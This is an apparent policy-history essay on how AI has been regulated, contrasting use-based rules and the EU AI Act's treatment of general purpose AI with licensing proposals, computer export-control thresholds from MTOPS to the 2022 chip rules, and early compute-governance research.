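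The paper suggested minimal requirements for open models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold amount of compute, because somebody could download a model from just below the threshold and train it further until it crossed the line. Those requirements might be light, but they would reach many more developers than a licence, which is usually said to apply only to a handful of the most powerful models and leave other open projects alone.

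Licensing also requires a standard that applicants can pass or fail, and in 2023 nobody had a good one for dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues said that existing tests relied heavily on the judgement of individual testers. They wanted tests that were consistent across models, cheap and safe to run, and strongly indicative of real danger. If an agency had started issuing licences before such tests existed, it might have approved models on weak evidence or delayed them without good reason. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, warned of "check-box certification" that would distract officials from enforcing existing law.

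The best argument for requiring approval before good tests exist comes from the history of medicine. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski, one of the project's advisers, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, the approval requirement makes companies develop the tests. Companies that treat fines as a routine cost would also take an agency more seriously if it could keep their product off the market.

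Kapczynski's point is persuasive for an algorithm with a specific task, like those in Tutt's examples. A drug company tests a medicine for a particular disease and can compare patients who took it with patients who did not. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses to test. An approval requirement would still push companies to look for known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but their tests could not show that a model was safe in general.

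*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more damage than delaying a medicine, because it might slow work across the whole economy. This is a strong argument against long reviews of every new model, but a weaker one against short reviews of a few. It also assumes that the benefits of early release outweigh the harm from a bad release, which is what a review would be meant to determine.

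Graham said that a licensing system that ignored China would never quite work. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying the rules to any model that people in a country could use, wherever its developer was based. A company would then gain little by moving abroad if it still wanted American customers. But such a rule would not stop a foreign government from building a dangerous model for itself.

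### Approval before release since 2023

Supporters of licensing kept refining the comparison with medicines. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) emphasised that the FDA oversees a product during development as well as inspecting it at the end. The FDA agrees a testing plan with the developer, can see the trial data, and makes the developer prove safety at a series of "approval gates". An AI regulator that worked this way would be involved during development, as Anderljung and colleagues had wanted, but developers would not necessarily need a separate licence to start training.

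Proposals to require approval for new AI models returned to Congress in late 2026. One of that year's bills, the MONITOR Act, would require developers of advanced models to get the government's permission before releasing them.

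## Why did policy before 2023 regulate uses of AI and not models?

In May 2023, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked the Senate to regulate particular uses of AI, which had been the usual approach for years. Under use-based regulation, a company's duties depend on what its system does, such as ranking job applicants or reading X-rays. The executive order's reporting duties and Altman's licensing proposal were model-level rules, which apply to the model itself. American officials had hardly considered such rules before 2023, though European governments had been arguing about something close to them since 2021.

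### American guidance from 2016 to 2023

In September 2016 a panel of 17 experts published the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel included Ryan Calo, who had proposed the robotics commission two years earlier, and Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who both criticised Musk in 2017. The panel agreed that attempts to regulate AI "in general would be misguided", because AI "isn't any one thing" and its risks differ from one field to another. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the passage with approval.

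AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* warned that misunderstandings about AI would add to the pressure for "tougher" regulation. It cited a study of privacy law in four European countries and the United States. In Spain and France, which had strict and detailed rules, companies concentrated on avoiding fines. In Germany and the United States, where the law set vaguer goals but had tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, companies took more responsibility for privacy themselves. This is evidence against detailed rules, but it doesn't settle whether to regulate uses or models, because a rule about models can be short and a rule about a single use, such as hiring software, can run to hundreds of pages.

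The panel also noticed a problem that later arose with general language models. Programmers often build software from components that other companies have made for no particular application. The panel thought that holding every component supplier to the standards of the most critical uses was neither feasible nor desirable, but it did not want unregulated components in safety-critical systems either. It offered no solution beyond more expertise in government.

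A month after the Stanford report, the Obama White House took much the same view. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the National Science and Technology Council, recommended starting with the rules that already covered a risk and asking whether they were adequate or needed adapting. For example, a drone rule that had taken effect that August allowed commercial flights of drones weighing under 55 pounds, by day, no higher than 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator, regardless of how sophisticated the drone's software was. The White House had also asked for public comments, and the general view among the 161 responses was that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time".

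Officials knew that "influential industry leaders" had warned about machines more intelligent than people. They thought general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that such fears "should have little impact on current policy". They thought the right policy was almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. They wanted the government to address existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on more distant ones. A federal subcommittee would watch for important milestones in AI, but companies had no duty to report them.

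The Trump administration gave agencies similar instructions in November 2020. *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), a White House budget office memorandum also known as M-21-06, covered only "narrow" AI, which learns to perform "domain-specific or specialized tasks". Russell Vought, the office's director, told agencies that "rigid, design-based regulations" would mostly be impractical because AI would change so fast. He wanted them to leave room for "sector- and application-specific approaches" and to compare an AI system's risks with those of whatever it replaced.

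OpenAI had released the language model GPT-3 earlier that year. Because GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs, it fell outside the memorandum on a strict reading. Vought's warning about rigid rules applies only partly to a compute threshold, which does not tell developers how to design anything but can go out of date just as a technical specification can.

Companies were making the same case. On 21 January 2020 IBM called for "precision regulation", a proposal that *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) covered that day. IBM's policy staff wrote that no "one-size-fits-all rules" could suit every industry. Under the proposal, a company would judge a system's risk by its intended use, how much of the decision was automatic and how heavily the user relied on it. Riskier systems would need a detailed assessment that outsiders could audit, and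 the rest would need only a brief one. Companies would also have to test for bias, explain important decisions and appoint someone responsible for AI ethics.

IBM wanted responsibility to go to whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. It distinguished "providers", who contribute research and tools, from "owners", and it seems to have assigned both training a model and running it commercially to the owner. This suited a bank that trained its own credit-scoring model, but not the later market, in which a few companies train models and thousands of others build products on them.

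In October 2022 the Biden White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles for automated systems that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. A hiring program was therefore covered whether it used a neural network or a simple formula. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The institute called it "use-case agnostic", but organisations that follow the framework judge a system's risks in the setting where they mean to use it.

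### The European Commission's four tiers

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, turned the use-based approach into a bill. Its proposed AI Act sorted systems into four tiers. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, gives examples of each:

| Tier | Consequence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Ban | Social scoring, manipulation |
| High risk | Assessment before sale | Systems used in education, employment, justice and immigration |
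| Limited risk | Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition |
| Minimal risk | Code of conduct | Spam filters, video games |

An estimated 10% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. A system's tier depended largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its supplier described in the instructions and sales material. A chatbot belonged in the third tier because people would talk to it, regardless of the size and abilities of the model behind it.

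### One model, two uses

People who favoured this approach held that harm depends on how AI is used. The same image-recognition program can sort holiday photographs or pick out a suspect for arrest, but a mistake can put an innocent person in jail only in the second case. They also trusted the regulators of cars, aircraft and medicines, who already had legal powers and knew how products in their fields could fail. In 2016 there was also little else to regulate, because companies sold AI for particular jobs, such as planning trips or choosing advertisements, and the White House saw little progress towards general-purpose AI.

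Suppose a company trains a general language model, which a recruitment firm uses to rank CVs and a tutoring firm uses to teach teenagers algebra. Under the Commission's draft, the CV ranker is high-risk, so the recruitment firm has to manage its risks, document how it works, arrange for people to oversee it and assess it before sale. The tutoring firm only has to tell pupils that they are talking to a machine, unless its system also marks exams or decides who gets into a school.

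This difference is sensible because a rejected applicant may lose a job for a reason she never learns, while a teacher can correct a poor explanation of quadratic equations. The recruitment firm is also in a good position to check for discrimination, because it knows which jobs it is filling and can compare how often the system rejects men and women. American law would produce the same result by different means, since employers must obey anti-discrimination law whatever software they use. IBM's paper also made this point.

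Now suppose the model has learned from its training text to mark down women's CVs. The recruitment firm may discover the bias, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. It can only adjust the results or find another supplier. The tutor may have a related fault, such as giving girls easier problems, but the tutoring firm has no similar duty to look for it. Every other customer has to find the fault separately, although the developer could have looked once for all of them. A different problem arises if a pupil asks the tutor for help with a cyberattack, because no regulator of hiring or education would be looking for that. Advocates of frontier rules emphasised this gap, among others, in 2023.

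Regulating by use therefore suits the differences between hiring and tutoring products but deals badly with the underlying model they share. European governments were already arguing about such models before ChatGPT existed.

### General purpose AI enters the European draft

The Commission's draft had left out general models. According to minutes quoted by Schyns, the Commission had seen no need to define them "as only high-risk use is regulated". Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, but this part of the account is based on official records that the group obtained through freedom of information requests.

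The draft then went to the European Parliament and to the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate laws. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating six-month presidency in late 2021, added "general purpose AI" to the text to exempt it. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the explanation that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Putting one on the market would therefore trigger no duties, but anyone who then sold it for a high-risk use would count as its provider and take on all the duties.

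Slovenia's reason, given in a progress report (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2021), was that the developer of the general system might have little or no influence over whether the final product complied. In the example above, the recruitment firm would have carried every duty for the CV ranker and the model's developer none. This followed naturally from basing the law on intended purposes. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) described trying to fit general systems into such a law as forcing a square peg into a round hole.

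France reversed the exemption in May 2022. Its text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), imposed duties on the developer of any general purpose system that others might use for a high-risk purpose. The developer would have to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and meet standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would also have to assess its own compliance, keep the documents for ten years and help the companies that built on its system. France left out the high-risk rules on keeping logs and human oversight, which mostly concern a system in use.

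Small and medium-sized companies were exempt, and so was any developer that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the developer had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. So the developer in the example could not have relied on warnings such as "not for recruitment" while knowingly supplying recruiters.

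The French text went only partway towards regulating models themselves. It was new in placing duties on a model's developer before anybody had chosen a use. But those duties still existed because of the high-risk uses on the Commission's list, so a model that was dangerous in some other way would have received no extra scrutiny.

### Who wanted the change and who resisted it

According to the minutes of a meeting on 17 May 2022, some governments welcomed the French proposal, but others wanted general purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation".

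The Future of Life Institute wanted to go further than France. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published the same month, proposed that developers of general systems enter them in an EU database, assess foreseeable misuse and have an outside body check their documents and quality controls before sale. The reasons were mostly practical. European start-ups could not fix or even fully examine the large American models they used, and one flaw "can affect many downstream AI applications". The paper's examples of harm were extremist content, anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data, which were far less severe than the catastrophes that had worried Musk and Altman.

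This plan was the closest that any of these EU drafts came to a licence for general models. Six months before ChatGPT's release, it already set out a purpose, an instrument (the outside assessment), a legal basis (the EU's power to regulate its single market) and a trigger (the ability to do many different tasks). But the trigger would have covered a great many ordinary systems along with the few most powerful ones, and the Council never adopted the plan.

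Large technology companies opposed even the French version. Google's Marian Croak argued publicly in April 2022 that responsibility should fall on the companies that adapt a model for a specific task. In a paper sent to the Commission that July, which Schyns also quotes, Google wrote that general purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the rules would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on such systems.

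These companies had an obvious interest in passing the work to their customers, but part of their argument was sound. A developer cannot test a CV ranker for fairness without knowing the jobs, the applicants and how recruiters will use the scores. It can still test the model for common biases and tell customers what it found. France's proposal to make developers share information would have helped with this.

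BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of employers' groups, published its objections to broad regulation of general purpose AI on 30 November, the day of ChatGPT's release. It wrote that such regulation "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and could cut Europe off from products that used these systems in high-risk fields. The federation asked for an assessment of the likely effects first.

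On the other side, ten civil society groups had published a letter in October asking for duties on developers. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) quotes their argument that only a handful of companies, all rich and with "huge computational capabilities", supplied these systems.

That was one of the few mentions of computing power in the dispute. The Future of Life Institute's paper had included a graph of the computation used to train well-known systems, but the institute did not propose a threshold. Neither the Slovenian article nor the French ones mention computing power. The Council's October 2022 definition, which Mozilla (2022) quotes, was still a list of functions such as translation and image recognition.

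That definition could cover a small open-source translation program as easily as GPT-3, a problem that a compute threshold would have solved. France's exemption for small companies was a poor substitute, because a company's size doesn't determine how powerful or harmful its models are. The final Act included a threshold of 10^25 operations, but negotiators added it after ChatGPT's release.

### The Czech compromise and the final Act

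The Czech presidency postponed the argument over general purpose systems. Its text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), would apply some of the high-risk requirements to these systems, but only after a later measure had specified how. The Commission would first have to consult people and assess the effects in detail, and governments would still make the final decision.

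The governments' ambassadors unanimously agreed to the text of the Czech compromise on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT launched, so it was not a reaction to ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) places the proposal "just after the launch of ChatGPT", which is true of the ministers' meeting on 6 December but not of the ambassadors' agreement. Before the launch, governments had agreed that developers of general systems should have some duties but had not settled what those duties would be.

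In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory blames the delay on a "lobby blitz" that had the desired result. The documents show heavy lobbying, and the promised assessment resembles what BusinessEurope wanted. But some governments had opposed the French text within days of its publication, and wanting to study an unfamiliar technology before regulating it is also a plausible motive.

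ChatGPT made postponement much harder to defend. Parliament had been debating general purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and in 2023 it proposed separate duties for foundation models. By the end of that year the Council of the European Union was considering a new AI Office to supervise general purpose *models*, while national authorities continued to supervise AI *systems*. The final Act, passed in 2024, has rules for both models and systems.

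### Uses and models in 2026

In Europe, use-based regulation survives as one of two layers. The high-risk tier is still the core of the AI Act, and the changes governments have been negotiating in 2026 are meant to simplify how the Act works, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). In the United States, Trump revoked the executive order, which ended its reporting duties for large models, but agencies can still apply older laws on discrimination, medicines and consumer protection to AI. Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would regulate frontier models.

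People who prefer use-based rules still argue that a model's size doesn't reliably indicate the harm it does. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on the largest models in September 2024, he objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a lighter law that required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

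Newsom's objection is right about hiring, because an official can't tell from a report on a training run whether a CV ranker discriminates, and the report doesn't help the rejected applicant. The objection is weaker against rules about weapons or cyberattacks, since criminals ignore rules on use anyway. The older claim that general models were not yet products has been plainly wrong since ChatGPT was released.

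The two kinds of rule can also apply to the same company. If a model's developer sells its own CV-ranking tool, both the AI Office and a national authority have a reason to supervise it. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the European Union (2026) was still asking governments for flexibility in negotiating how to divide that supervision.

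## When did law first draw lines by computing power?

American export law was sorting computers by a single number decades before European negotiators spent 2022 trying to define general purpose AI by what it could do. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, reports that in 1992 the Department of Commerce began requiring a licence to export any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second.

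The controls themselves were older. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of foundation models, mentions American policies of the 1970s that restricted sales of powerful computers to the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies also kept a common list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. Officials could deal with these machines almost product by product because there were so few of them.

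Officials worried mainly about weapons design, codebreaking and battlefield command. A country that had already tested nuclear weapons could use simulations to run fewer tests and hide its progress. But it also needed secret data from real explosions, and engineers had designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. Officials used computing power as a stand-in for a danger they could not measure directly, and did so again in the 2023 order.

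### MTOPS and the country tiers

The limits of the 1990s used a measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters could calculate it from a computer's design without running a test. The Intel 386, a personal computer chip of the 1980s, scored about 6 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000.

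President Bill Clinton announced a new system in October 1995, and it took effect the following January. It divided the world into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | Never |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
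| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Always, and officials almost always refused |

In tier 3, exporters had to work out for themselves whether a buyer was military. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, warned in a 1998 report, *Export Controls*, that this was especially difficult in China. A Sun Microsystems computer had reportedly been found at a Chinese army weapons institute in Changsha. Russia reportedly got 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licensing rules.

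Congress added a reporting duty in November 1997, in the defence authorisation act for 1998. Anyone planning to export a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify the Department of Commerce. The exporter needed a licence if Commerce or one of four other bodies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy, objected in writing within ten days, according to the U.S. Code's *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers*. The government also had to check on the computers after delivery.

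The 1997 duty closely resembles the reporting duty in section 4.2 of the 2023 order. Both required a company to tell Commerce about its plans when computing power exceeded a limit. However, the 1997 duty applied only to sales abroad, and one objection could turn it into a licensing requirement, which could not happen under section 4.2.

The 1998 act also made the limits harder to change. The president could raise the notification limit only after sending Congress a report on foreign supplies of similar computers, all their potential military uses and the effect on national security. The new limit took effect six months after the report, a wait Congress later cut to 60 days. The 2023 order simply told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly.

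### How ordinary computers overtook the limits

Even with these reports to write, presidents raised the limits repeatedly. The figures below, from McLoughlin and Fergusson, are the licensing limits for civilian buyers in tier 3:

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

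The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years. From August 2000 the same figure applied to military buyers, whose limit had therefore risen even more.

Officials mostly based the new thresholds on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers with a score of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they chose 28,000. The 190,000 threshold matched a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. This was a practical way to avoid licensing thousands of ordinary sales, but the thresholds were a poor guide to which computers were dangerous.

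In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 was fast enough to come under the export controls, and Apple used this in its advertising. Steve Jobs boasted that there were more than 50 countries to which the company could not export it. A television commercial surrounded the computer with tanks, as Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* recounts. Jobs was exaggerating, since sales to the roughly 50 countries in tier 3 required licences but were not banned.

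### What the auditors found

GAO gave its harshest verdict in December 2000, when *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because it controlled individual computers, while buyers could link many uncontrolled ones into a cluster. People had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the newest limit, from parts that were easy to buy. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, said that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". But staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the work by hand.

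The auditors also criticised MTOPS itself because it depended heavily on processor clock speed and left out how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory or move it between parts. Experts who met in 1997 had found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. An advisory committee had looked at three other measures, but none solved the problem of clusters.

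The White House had also not given Congress the analysis that the 1998 act required. The report justifying the limit of 28,000 MTOPS covered only 22 of the 172 military uses that researchers had found for computers up to that speed. For 47 of the 172, they had found examples running on computers of between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change released for civilian buyers. The report also did not explain how any particular use would affect American security. GAO had found gaps in the previous year's justification (*Export Controls*, 1999) and called for more thorough analysis after the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS (*Export Controls*, 2002).

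The government may not have needed to raise the limits so quickly. In *Export Controls*, testimony based on its 1998 work, GAO said that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers had reported no lost sales in those countries. The usual argument for raising the limits, that buyers would go elsewhere, was therefore weak at the time, though clusters soon made it much stronger.

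Some people defended MTOPS as imperfect but better than no measure. Clinton came to favour ending the controls on computers but kept them because the 1998 act required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those requirements.

### A new measure in 2006

The government replaced MTOPS in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, explained why in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula treated clusters of cheap processors much like specialised supercomputers. It also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had become good at, and so could overstate a computer's capability at scientific work by up to a factor of two.

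The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the precision that scientific simulations often need. It then applied a weight to each processor:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + …

Here R is a processor's peak speed in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second, and W is a weight that depends on the processor's type. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, had a weight of 0.9, and all others had 0.3. The bureau required a licence to export computers above 0.75 weighted teraflops to tier 3 countries. That threshold equalled a peak speed of about 0.83 teraflops for a computer with vector processors and 2.5 teraflops for one with other processors.

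This corrected some of the formula's faults, but any fixed number would still become outdated. GAO also found in its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that the White House had again failed to meet all three of the 1998 act's requirements. The president sent Congress reports on further increases to the threshold in 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and in 2016.

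### The chip rules of October 2022

A measure that ignored short numbers was poorly suited to AI, because developers usually train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The rules that Commerce introduced on 7 October 2022 counted them again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if it met two conditions:

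- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

A chip could reach 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. An H100 scores about 16,000. The condition on data exchange matters because developers spread a large training run over many chips that must keep exchanging results, so a fast chip with slow connections is much less useful.

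The bureau would refuse most applications, except some involving American or allied companies' operations in China. It expected the new limits to bring about 1,600 more applications a year.

The same rule covered complete supercomputers, which it defined as systems with a combined theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops for 64-bit numbers, or 200 for 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is 10^15 floating-point operations per second, and the space is about the size of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. Exporters needed a licence for many kinds of chips and computer equipment if they knew the goods would go into such a system in China. The bureau counted all the computing power within that space together, which dealt with part of the old problem of clusters.

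The bureau gave AI as one of its reasons. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons and monitor its citizens, and that the bureau wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for such purposes. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites Chris Miller, author of a history of the chip industry, who thinks "the real cause" of the rules was the National Security Council's belief that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

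Nuclear weapons also remained a reason for the 2022 rule. The bureau cited its 2015 restrictions on exports to four Chinese organisations, which it had imposed because it believed their supercomputers were helping with nuclear explosives work. The 2022 rule, issued less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, combined this old policy on weapons laboratories with a newer concern about AI.

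### Hardware speed and the size of a training run

All these export limits, from 195 MTOPS to the chip rules, are based on how fast hardware can work, so an official can apply them before anyone switches the computer on. The 2022 rule required exporters to use the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

A limit on training compute depends on running time as well as speed. A system at the 2022 supercomputer limit of 200 petaflops would need nearly 16 years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. But 10,000 chips, each just too slow to fall under the chip rule, could do it in just over a year at full speed. A fast cluster might also run only weather forecasts and never train a reportable model.

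The limits in the 2023 order compare with the export rules as follows:

| Part of the order | What it measured | Closest export rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on computing clusters | Speed | The 2022 definition of a supercomputer |
| Reports on models | Total operations in training | None |
| Planned reports on foreign cloud customers | Total operations, on a cluster above the speed limit | Export controls, which also concern foreign access |

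Like the earlier rules, the cluster provision added up the theoretical speed of all the machines in one place and included a condition on their connections. The wording is also close, with "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" in 2022 and "theoretical maximum computing capacity" in 2023. Commerce was responsible for both. It is reasonable to suspect that the order's drafters borrowed from the chip rules, although the resemblance alone doesn't prove it.

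The order's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second was 500 times the export rules' supercomputer limit, if both count operations on 32-bit numbers. The export rules were meant to keep hardware out of China, while the order only required owners to report it.

Later proposals have often combined a threshold for total training operations with one for computing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, lists two proposals that would prohibit training runs above 10^27 operations. One would also prohibit computing speeds above 10^19 operations per second, and the other would prohibit speeds above 10^20.

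### Did anyone in 2023 see a precedent?

Some critics compared the order with earlier technology controls, though not always with computer controls. Days after Biden signed it, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, attacked its fixed figures in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He wrote that every engineer had worked on a system that somebody later had to rebuild because of a built-in limit. As a historical example, he cited old encryption rules that limited the number of bits in a key.

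In *The AI Executive Order*, published in November 2023, the law firm Morrison Foerster expected some developers to build models and clusters just below the order's limits, because Nvidia had responded to the newer export controls by designing chips just below the limits in those rules. This is a good objection to any published threshold, but it is stronger against the chip limits. A seller can design a chip around those limits and then make thousands of copies, while a developer that stays below 10^26 operations has to accept a smaller training run each time.

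Freethink drew the clearest comparison with the computer controls of the 1990s slightly later. It looked back 25 years to the Power Mac, suggested that the order's thresholds might echo that episode, and argued that rules had to change with the technology. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of the field, also noted that thresholds would need to change as hardware and algorithms improved.

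The Power Mac case is only partly comparable to the 2023 thresholds. Faster chips eventually brought ordinary desktop computers up to the controlled level, and officials had to raise the limit or require licenses for a consumer product. Faster chips also make a training run of 10^26 operations cheaper, so more developers would have to report over time. But the amount of computation that triggers a report stays the same, and filing a report costs a company far less than losing a sale.

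### The chip rules since 2022

Commerce's 2023 revision of the chip rules covered the chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the first limits, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). The rules also covered some general-purpose processors, which officials probably never intended, according to *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration brought total training compute into export policy with a framework that defined the frontier as 10^26 operations and aimed to keep a middle group of countries at least a generation behind it, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The supercomputer rule remained in use, and the government told Nvidia that exports of its H20 chip violated it, according to the Institute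 for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. In 2026 Brookings discussed the Trump administration's moves to loosen the chip controls. Lawfare reported that the United States also applied export controls to an AI model for the first time that year, and that the company withdrew its models from everyone because it could not separate users by nationality in real time.

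## How far had researchers developed compute governance by the end of 2022?

Export officials used operations per second to decide which computers to keep from foreign armies. Compute governance applies a similar idea to AI developers. A government that can observe or restrict chips, data centres and training runs can influence which models people build. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers had a good case for monitoring compute and good data on how much developers used. They had written much less about what companies should have to tell the government and when.

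### From limiting computers to measuring training

In an early and far blunter proposal, the computer scientist Anthony Berglas wanted to limit the production of ever more powerful computers so that no program would have enough processing power to become dangerously intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), he argued that a computer about as good at programming as people are could program a copy of itself, that its intelligence would then rise exponentially, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would probably destroy humanity. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy later included limits on hardware in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, their survey of ways to deal with machines of human-level intelligence.

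A limit on production would have applied to everybody. Hospitals, weather forecasters and video game players would all have had slower machines because somebody else's program might become dangerous. In 2008 there was no obvious way to narrow the rule, since nobody could identify a kind of computing that only dangerous AI would need. This changed in the 2010s, when developers began to train neural networks on large numbers of specialised chips. A government could then focus on a few enormous projects and leave other computing alone.

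In *AI and Compute*, a blog post from May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI showed how quickly those projects were growing. They estimated the total operations used to train well-known systems and found that the largest totals had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold each year. Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, the work that a machine performing 10^15 operations per second does in a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. The executive order's main threshold of 10^26 operations would be nearly 1.2 million petaflop/s-days.

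The order later used the same quantity for models, but Amodei and Hernandez used it to argue that people should prepare for much more capable systems. They did not suggest that any legal duty should begin at a particular total.

### Hwang's argument for hardware

The policy argument had appeared two months earlier in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018). Hwang complained that writers on AI's effects on society treated computing power merely as what had made recent progress possible. One of his examples was the Obama White House's 2016 report on AI, which mentioned more powerful computers in passing as one of three causes of the progress, along with more data and better algorithms.

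Tim Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, thought that hardware also affected who could use AI and who would profit from it. Some new methods let developers replace data with computing power. In simulation learning, for instance, a robot practises in a virtual world, and in self-play, a program improves by competing against itself. A company with plenty of chips could therefore enter an industry such as farm machinery without years of records from real farms. Hwang expected this to help companies like Google and Facebook, which already had the chips.

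He concluded that hardware and its production offered governments "one tangible point of control", because they were more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and harder to hide. Many organisations were then writing ethical principles for AI, and he expected these to become harder to enforce as more people became able to use the technology. He suggested export controls, trade policy, subsidies for domestic chip-making and standards for the design of AI hardware.

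Export controls became the most important of Hwang's suggestions with the chip rules of October 2022. None of his suggestions, though, would have required a developer to report a training run. He was mainly interested in who made the chips and who could get them.

Hwang also cautioned that methods that learn from a few examples, or that transfer knowledge from one task to another, might reduce the need for computing power. Restrictions on hardware could speed up that research, because developers who feared losing access to chips would have more reason to find ways of using fewer. He thought large amounts of computing power would probably remain necessary, but he wanted any policy to allow for the possibility that they would not.

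### Hardware joins the policy agenda in 2020

In April 2020 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and a large group of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, about how outsiders could check AI developers' claims. Its three hardware recommendations were that industry and universities develop security features for AI chips, that at least one laboratory measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail and publish what it learned, and that governments pay for more computing power for academics, who could then test companies' claims.

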